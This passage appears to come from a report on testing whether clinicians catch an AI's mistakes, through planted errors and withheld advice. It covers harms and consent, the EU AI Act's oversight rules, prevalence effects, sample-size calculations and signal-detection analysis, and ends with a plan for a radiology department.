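A manager who sent the vacation email in January and the login email in June would see failures fall from about 31% to 3% even if no one had learned anything. Clinics that ran reliance drills would have the same problem, because doctors would seem more careful in a month when the planted errors were obvious. To find out whether feedback works, a clinic would have to give the same errors to some staff who receive no feedback.

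More than half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. Those who had finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those in the interactive groups who had not finished one. Ho and colleagues think this may reflect real learning, because finishing a fixed page brought no such benefit. But the exercise required answers to every question, while a fixed page required only pressing a button at the end, so the people who finished the exercise may have been more careful to begin with.

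Earlier field trials were no more encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study by Lain and colleagues of about 14,000 employees, in which those who received training failed more often than those who did not. In a smaller follow-up, training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning staff about the consequences of failing again, which suggests that the benefit came from the reminder.

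The San Diego trial measured clicks, not whether staff became so wary that they ignored genuine emails, which would be the equivalent of rejecting good advice from an AI. It also can't show whether running simulations makes staff more careful, because all five groups received the fake emails.

Reliance drills might work better than phishing drills, since a doctor who has nearly sent a patient dangerous advice may take the lesson more seriously than someone who clicked on a fake vacation policy. But checking every AI draft throughout the day takes much more time than deleting a suspicious email. The evidence so far gives employers better reason to use drills to measure their staff's vigilance than to improve it.

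### Who could be harmed

The most obvious danger in the email drill is that the false advice reaches the patient. Blocking the message should prevent this, but the block has to work every time. Even in San Diego, technical staff set up the email system wrongly in some months, and in two of them a filter intercepted nearly all the fake emails meant for one of the untrained groups. The researchers lost some data, but nobody was hurt. If a clinic made a similar mistake with its block, a patient might take the ibuprofen.

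The doctor could also act on the draft without sending it, for example by phoning the patient or changing a prescription before finishing her reply. The clinic would need to tell her about the error as soon as the drill ended and delete the false text from the patient's record, where a colleague might later mistake it for real advice.

Withholding trials can also do harm by depriving people of help. In the worked example with 1,000 mammograms, the AI raised the radiologists' accuracy by 10.5 percentage points, so hiding its advice on 50 scans would result in about five fewer correct readings. The hospital could avoid most of this loss by showing the radiologist the advice after she has recorded her own reading and letting her revise that reading before it becomes final, though this has the drawbacks of any answer-first test. In the email example, a withholding trial does little harm because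 the patient still gets a reply from a doctor who often ignores the drafts.

Staff can consent to drills without knowing when they will happen. Employees in San Diego knew that the hospital sent fake phishing emails but not on which days, and it assured them that the results would not affect their employment. A clinic could explain beforehand what kinds of error it will plant, roughly how often, and who will see the results. This would probably make doctors more careful than usual, at least for a while, so the hit rate would overstate how often they normally catch errors. But doctors who discover a secret programme may never trust the clinic's software again.

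Patients have not agreed to these drills, so a doctor's consent cannot justify exposing them to wrong advice. Even a harmless drill may make them wait longer for an answer.

Using drills to discipline people would be unfair as well as unpopular. If a doctor uses 20 drafts a day and one in every thousand contains a planted error, she will see four or five planted errors a year. Even if she catches 80% of them, she has a 67% chance of missing at least one of five. In San Diego, 56% of employees fell for at least one test email in eight months, and 9.8% fell for three or more. By a rough calculation from the published click rates, 6% or 7% would have failed that often by chance if all employees had been equally likely to fall for each email. Some employees were more gullible than others, but a manager who punished everyone with three or more failures would punish many who were just unlucky.

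The effect on trust depends on how doctors react to being tricked. If one draft in 50 contains a serious error, planting one more in every thousand raises the error rate from 2% to 2.1%, which gives doctors almost no new reason to doubt the AI. But they may remember the trick better than the correct drafts. The clinic can check by counting how often doctors discard correct drafts before and after a drill. If that number rises, the drill is making doctors distrust the AI, and the clinic should change the debriefing or plant fewer errors.

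### Safer drills and less realistic ones

An employer can reduce these risks in several ways, but most of them make the drill less like ordinary work.

| Safeguard | How it protects people | What it costs in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting the action | Software blocks the message or order before it takes effect | Little before the first drill, but the block reveals the test and may make the doctor more careful afterwards |
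| Replaying past cases | The case is closed, so no current patient depends on the answer | The doctor may recognise the case or notice that the patient isn't hers |
| Separate test sessions | Nothing the doctor does reaches a patient | She knows that she is being tested and may have fewer interruptions |

Interception suits work that passes through a single digital step, such as sending an email, but not surgery in which the surgeon acts on an AI's advice within seconds. Replayed cases suit radiologists, who often read scans from people they have never met, better than family doctors, who know many of their patients and will look up the records of the rest. Replayed cases also let the tester use mistakes the AI really made.

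Separate sessions are the only acceptable choice when a mistake could be catastrophic. Hunter and colleagues would never run a live drill in nuclear command and control. They would use a training environment to test military staff who watch for attacks, with long sessions to imitate the monotony of the real job. Biro and colleagues' study of patient emails was also a simulation. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, a tutorial on testing AI that handles patient messages, recommends testing new tools first on an isolated system because connecting an unfinished tool to live health records can corrupt data.

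Test sessions may still give useful warnings. If most doctors miss a dangerous error when they know someone is watching, the clinic has little reason to expect them to do better on a busy afternoon. A good result is harder to interpret and might justify a live drill with interception.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Hunter and colleagues suggest that the law may push organisations towards reliance drills, and give Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act as an example, though its current text does not require them. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override or stop it, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output.

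Awareness is a weak requirement, since Vicente and Matute's participants followed an AI even though most of them had noticed its mistakes. Article 14 does not require anyone to test whether staff catch errors, either by planting them or by withholding advice. Its closest provision to a check on human judgement covers AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most such uses, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

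Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets its start date at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Employers previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, and now they must take measures to support that understanding.

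Regulators have yet to decide what counts as good evidence of oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to set clear standards for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own automation bias. In May 2026 the EU's data protection supervisor published a checklist on human oversight of automated decisions. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, it covers training, logs, performance indicators and whether staff have the authority to override the system. An organisation could use the hit rate from a drill as one of those indicators, and this would be more informative than a training attendance record.

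Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, comes closer to recommending drills. The optional measures in its *Human review* include "mystery shopping exercises", in which an organisation gives deliberately misleading information to people who review an AI's decisions. Oddly, reviewers are supposed to receive this information if they disagree with the AI. That would test whether they can defend a correct decision under pressure, but it would miss reviewers who always agree with the AI.

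## How many trials to run, how often, and how to analyse them

To measure how well its staff catch an AI's mistakes, an employer needs a large enough sample of mistakes. Suppose a radiology department reads 200 scans a day with an AI that is wrong on 1% of them. The AI makes two errors a day, so the department needs 50 working days to collect 100 errors. Finding out which scans they were on may take much longer. The experiment in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) accepted a mammogram as normal only if the woman had shown no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards.

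The department could collect 100 errors in 25 days by planting wrong advice on 2% of scans, which adds four errors a day. But its radiologists would then see six pieces of wrong advice a day instead of two, and that increase could change the behaviour the department wants to measure.

### Why frequent traps make operators look better

Experiments show how large the prevalence effect can be, meaning the tendency to miss rare targets. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search pictures that loosely resembled airport X-rays. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) ran a similar experiment in which 20 people looked for tools among toys, fruit and other objects. Half of the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer.

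Over nine months, Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 hospital radiologists. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single session.

| Experiment | Missed when half the images had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 7% | 30% (1% of images had one) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 31% (2% had one) |
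| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% (2% had one) |
| Evans and colleagues | 12% | 30% (about 1% had one) |

Fleck and Mitroff found no significant prevalence effect among people who could correct themselves. They concluded that people had often seen the rare target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They doubted that rarity explained the tumours radiologists miss, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and the volunteers took less than three seconds. But with only ten people in each group, Fleck and Mitroff could easily have missed a modest effect.

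The hospital results suggest that radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers during ordinary work, and all six readers found seven of those 15 in the later session. The settings also differed in other ways, since the radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment. However, they would presumably try harder for patients they believed were real, which would have reduced the difference in missed cancers.

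An AI's mistake is also a rare target, so planting more mistakes may help people notice them. The closest evidence is *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026). On a website for labelling medical images, 290 people looked for cancerous white blood cells. A third of the images were test images, and people saw the right answer after each one. The rest were ordinary images, and the share showing a cancerous cell stayed at 20%. When the share among the test images was also 20%, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the ordinary images. When it was 50%, they missed fewer of those cells but raised more false alarms on these images.

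This could mislead the radiology department. Suppose its radiologists catch 50% of the AI's errors when it is wrong on 1% of scans, but 60% when planted errors raise that rate to 3%. The department will measure a hit rate of 60% during testing, but the rate will fall back to 50% when testing stops. Checking natural errors from the same weeks won't reveal the problem, because the radiologists will catch 60% of those too. To look for this effect, the department could plant errors at a low rate for some randomly chosen radiologists and at a higher rate for others. If the higher-rate group catches a larger share, the hit rate in ordinary work is probably lower than in either group.

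It is hard to say how much a change from 1% to 3% would matter. Evans and colleagues added test cases that raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and thought these were too few to affect the radiologists. Data from a video game give some reason to doubt this. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time and only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. If that pattern holds, tripling the frequency has about the same effect whether it starts at 0.1% or 1%. But those figures are for individual kinds of item, and players were looking for 78 kinds at once.

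The kind of error planted also matters. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which students searched for a letter T or O among similar shapes. Extra trials with a known target helped them find more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials, raising detection from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target they met most often in the extra trials, and did not search more of the display. When all the extra trials contained one letter, students got no better at finding the other. A hospital that planted only unmarked tumours might therefore make its radiologists better at finding those, but no better at rejecting false marks.

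Rarity does not always have this effect. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people sorted pictures of galaxies into two types. When most pictures showed one type, people made more mistakes on that type, perhaps because a long run of the same answer made them doubt themselves. A tester should therefore measure the effect of the trap rate instead of assuming its size or direction.

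### How many trials are enough

A radiologist who catches all 30 errors that a tester plants may still miss nearly 10% of errors in general. Someone who misses 9.5% of errors has a 5% chance of catching 30 in a row (0.905³⁰ = 0.05), so a perfect score on 30 planted errors rules out only miss rates above 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence. To rule out a miss rate above 1%, the tester would need to plant about 300 errors and the radiologist would need to catch them all.

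Comparing two conditions takes more trials. If p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies in the two conditions, the number of independent trials needed in each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling an accuracy of 80% from one of 70% requires an n of 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290. Telling 80% from 75% requires about 1,090, because halving the difference nearly quadruples the number of trials.

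The formula assumes that each trial gives fresh information. Trials on the same person give less, because a careful radiologist will probably catch the second trap if she caught the first. If each operator faces m traps, and the correlation between two results from the same operator is ρ, the total number of trials has to be divided by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 operators, 25 traps each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 500 traps carry about as much information as 147 independent ones. The table shows why recruiting more operators is better than testing the same ones more often.

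| Operators | Traps each | Total traps | Equivalent independent traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 147 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 263 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 357 |
| 20 | 250 | 5,000 | 193 |

If the correlation between trials by the same operator is 0.1, 20 operators can never provide more information than 200 independent trials (20 ÷ 0.1), however many traps they face. To tell 80% from 70% by comparing two separate groups, with 25 traps per operator, a tester would need about 986 trials per group (290 × 3.4, where 3.4 adjusts for the correlation), or 40 operators in each.

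In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) kept this problem small by giving 228 intensive-care physicians up to six difficult cases each and hiding the AI's advice on only one, chosen at random. The physicians picked one of the best treatments in 106 of 225 unaided decisions (47.1%, 95% confidence interval 42.1% to 53.1%). Each physician contributed at most one unaided decision, so differences between physicians did not reduce the information in this figure.

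A crossover study also avoids most of the penalty, because comparing each operator's results with and without the advice cancels out her skill. The comparison does not cancel out variation in how strongly the advice affects different people.

### Operators and cases are both samples

A hospital that tests 20 radiologists on 25 planted errors wants the result to apply to other errors too. If the 25 happen to be easy to spot, every radiologist will do well, and testing another hundred radiologists on the same errors will not correct the result. Planted errors can differ in difficulty as much as the fake phishing emails at San Diego did.

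Suppose hit rates for different planted errors typically differ from their average by 20 percentage points. With a set of 25 errors, chance in which ones the tester chose typically shifts the overall hit rate by 20 ÷ √25 = 4 points. With four errors, the typical shift is 10 points. Only a larger set of errors can reduce it.

Researchers on reasoning have the same problem. As *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains, they want to draw conclusions about logical arguments in general, not just the ones in their experiment, but the traditional analysis treats only the participants as a sample. A *mixed-effects model* can treat both the people and the cases as samples. For a yes-or-no result, a simple version is

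log-odds of a right decision = a + b × (1 if the advice is wrong, 0 if there is no advice) + u + v

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The term u is higher for better operators, v is higher for easier cases, and both average zero. The model estimates how much u and v vary and accounts for this variation when calculating the uncertainty in b, the effect of wrong advice.

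For an average operator and case, an a of 1.39 corresponds to 80% accuracy without advice, and a b of −0.54 lowers this to 70%. For a harder case with v = −1, the same b lowers accuracy from 60% to 46%. A fuller version of the model also lets b vary between operators, because some people follow wrong advice much more readily than others. Leaving out this variation may make the result look more certain than it is.

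*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a model of this kind to 14,789 judgements by 1,277 people, who decided whether a person or an AI had written each text. The same 678 texts appeared in every condition, so the researchers could separate the difficulty of a text from the effect of the explanation shown with it.

The simple formula for n does not cover experiments that sample both people and cases. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people by 40 items, for reaction-time experiments. That figure is not a target for trap trials, because their results are yes-or-no and the effects they look for may be larger. A better way to choose the sample size is to simulate the planned experiment many times with plausible numbers and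 count how often the analysis finds the effect. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used this method to calculate that 340 participants were needed for an 82% chance of detecting a small effect.

A very small department has too few people for the model to estimate how much operators vary. Simulations in *Fixed or random?* suggest that the number of groups makes little difference to the rate of false positives once there are at least five, although the simulated data were plant heights, not yes-or-no decisions. A department with three radiologists should probably report each one's results without generalising to other radiologists.

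### Good judgement or general suspicion

An operator can raise her hit rate just by rejecting more advice, so a tester also has to measure *false rejections*, the share of correct advice that the operator rejects. The two radiologists in this invented example have the same hit rate.

| | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected (hit rate) | 80% | 80% |
| Right advice rejected (false rejections) | 5% | 40% |
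| Discrimination, d′ | 2.49 | 1.09 |
| Threshold, c | 0.40 | −0.29 |

If the AI is wrong on 10 of 1,000 scans, both radiologists catch eight of the errors, but the first also rejects correct advice on about 50 scans and the second on 396.

The last two rows come from *signal detection theory*, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they require before acting. If H is the hit rate and F is the rate of false rejections, then

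d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. A higher d′ means the operator is better at distinguishing wrong advice from right, and a lower c means she rejects advice on weaker evidence. Z is infinite for 0% and 100%, so analysts often add half a case to each count and one to each total before calculating Z.

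Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, show why it can help to report both measures. They asked 290 people whether a theme linked some of the words in a set of 16. Some had no AI, some saw a simulated AI's recommendation, and some could explore the evidence with the AI but got no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But the three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than in the group without AI. In the group that had AI but no recommendations, c did not differ significantly from the group without AI.

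Here c is the threshold for accepting a theme, not for rejecting the AI's advice. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but it might have been an improvement. Baseline c was 1.16, so people were initially very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. The best threshold depends on how often themes are present and how bad each kind of mistake is. Still, a tester who measured only accuracy would have missed this change in how people decided.

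The same calculation helps explain why radiologists found more cancers when cancer was common. They also raised more false alarms in that session (27% of normal scans, up from 20%), though this difference could be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the overall rates, their threshold c fell by about 0.44 and d′ rose by about 0.42. They may have been both more willing to call a scan suspicious and better at recognising cancer, perhaps because they were concentrating harder.

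*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that researchers tried for the prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. False alarms did not increase in the letter-search experiments, but they were so rare there that a small increase would have been hard to detect.

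An AI gives plenty of right advice in ordinary work, but the tester has to know which advice was right. Using stored cases with confirmed answers solves this. Buser and colleagues note that airports using complete stored images of bags can include harmless bags and so measure false alarms, whereas most systems that add a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag do not measure them.

### When one trial changes the next

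*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people change as they use it. The paper defines four effects, which an invented example can illustrate. On a given day, radiologists who have never had the AI read 80% of scans correctly, those seeing its advice for the first time read 86%, and those who have had it for months read 90%. Long-time users who lose it that day read 77%.

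| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First-time users and people who never had the AI | 86 − 80 = +6 points |
| Habituation | Long-time users and first-time users | 90 − 86 = +4 points |
| Global | Long-time users and people who never had the AI | 90 − 80 = +10 points |
| Skilling | Long-time users without it today and people who never had it | 77 − 80 = −3 points |

Withholding trials on long-time users show a benefit of 13 points (90% against 77%). That is how much the department would lose if the software failed tomorrow, but it is more than the 10 points the department gained by introducing the AI.

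Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* to measure all four effects. Some operators always have the advice, some never do, some start at different times and some stop at different times. This design avoids the bias that comes from switching advice on and off between cases, but its estimates are less precise. A simpler comparison between operators who always have the advice and operators who never do can measure the global effect with fewer people.

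Traps can also change how much people trust the AI. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate after it made a mistake on an easy task than after a mistake on a hard one. An obvious trap may therefore reduce trust more than a subtle one, while also being a weaker test of vigilance.

A radiologist who notices that the AI's marks are missing may take extra care, which would make her unaided accuracy look too high. But she might instead take less care than usual. One physician in Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment wrote of the AI, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." If advice can make people more careful in this way, they may relax when it is gone.

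Colleagues also talk to each other. If a radiologist tells the others at lunch that the AI missed an enormous tumour that morning, they may all check its advice more closely in the afternoon. Wang and Baiocchi's methods allow a person's earlier cases to affect her later ones, but assume that her colleagues' cases do not. It is also hard to show that there is no carryover. Wang and Baiocchi note that researchers looked for it in the Wisconsin bail experiment and found none, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak.

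Testers can reduce these problems, usually by giving up some precision.

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it costs in precision |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the times of tests at random | Staff cannot predict the next one | Little, though an operator due to get 25 traps may get anywhere from about 15 to 35 |
| Delay feedback | Staff do not learn immediately that an error was a test | None directly |
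| Withhold advice for whole shifts | Operators switch less often between working with and without it | With 20 scans a shift and a correlation of 0.05 between them, each shift carries the information of about 10 independent scans |
| Assign whole operators to one condition | An operator's experience of one condition cannot affect her results in the other | The 500 trials in the earlier example are worth 147 |
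| Analyse the first trap separately | Measures how people respond before the traps have put them on guard | 20 operators provide only 20 results |

Random timing takes almost no extra effort, so there is little reason not to use it. Delaying feedback is less useful than it seems, because an operator who catches a planted error still sees that the AI was wrong. In the last of the letter-search experiments, the researchers concluded that the extra trials worked by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone.

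Analysing the first trap separately best protects against the first-failure effect but gives the least precise result. If 10 of 20 operators catch their first trap, the true rate could be from about 30% to 70%. Using all 500 traps would narrow the range to 42% to 58%, but that range would describe operators who had learned to expect traps. A tester can report both rates, and should worry if the first-trap rate is much lower than the overall rate.

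### A plan for one department

Suppose the radiology department has 20 radiologists, reads 200 scans a day for 250 days a year, and uses an AI that is wrong on 1% of them. The department can mix earlier patients' scans into the ordinary workload under invented names, as Evans and colleagues did. The software keeps the results out of real records and tells radiologists that a scan was a test if they report something suspicious on it, so nobody tries to call back an invented patient.

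The department collects 250 scans that the AI misread and 250 that it read correctly, all with confirmed diagnoses. It may need to borrow some of the misread scans from other hospitals that use the same AI. Two radiologists read each scan at random times during the year, one with the AI's original advice and one without any. This adds four scans a day, or 2% to the workload. Only one of the four comes with wrong advice, so radiologists see three pieces of wrong advice a day instead of two. About a quarter of the test scans show cancer, which raises the share of cancers among all scans from about 0.3% to 0.8%, slightly below the share in Evans and colleagues' study.

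Each day, the software also hides the AI's advice on two current patients' scans until the radiologist has recorded her own reading, which she can then revise. Radiologists therefore can't tell from missing advice that a patient is invented. They work as usual on all other scans.

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Share of misread scans that radiologists get right with the wrong advice | Hit rate on the AI's known errors |
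| Accuracy on misread scans without advice, minus accuracy with it | Net loss from wrong advice |
| Accuracy on correctly read scans with advice, minus accuracy without it | Net gain from right advice |
| Share of correctly read scans that radiologists get wrong despite the advice | Under-reliance |
| Current patients: agreement with the AI when its advice is visible, minus agreement when it is hidden | How much of the agreement the advice causes |
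| Current patients: how often a radiologist rejects the AI in the week after a trap, minus how often in other weeks | Carryover from traps to ordinary work |

The last comparison should include every trap, whether or not the radiologist caught it. The department randomised the timing of the traps, but not who caught them, and the radiologists who caught them may have been more sceptical to begin with.

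Half of the test scans are ones the AI misread, compared with 1% in ordinary work, so a simple average would make the AI look much worse than it is. To estimate its overall benefit, the department should first adjust the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice for the extra cancers among the test scans, then take 99% of the gain and subtract 1% of the loss. It can estimate the gain and the loss with a mixed-effects model that allows for differences between radiologists, between scans, and in how strongly the advice affects each radiologist.

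If radiologists read 50% of the misread scans correctly on their own and 30% with the wrong advice, the department would measure both the 30% hit rate and the 20-point loss to within about eight points either way. The margin for the loss would be slightly wider if the advice affected some radiologists much more than others. Only about 60 of the traps would be cancers that the AI missed, so the margin for the hit rate on those would be about 12 points either way.

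These results would be too imprecise for judging individuals. Each radiologist would face about 12 traps in a year, and someone who catches 30% of errors in the long run could easily catch anywhere from one to seven. Even for the whole department, the catch rate on the 20 first traps would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points. If four similar departments followed the same plan, each with its own set of scans, they could pool their results and halve all the department-wide margins of error.
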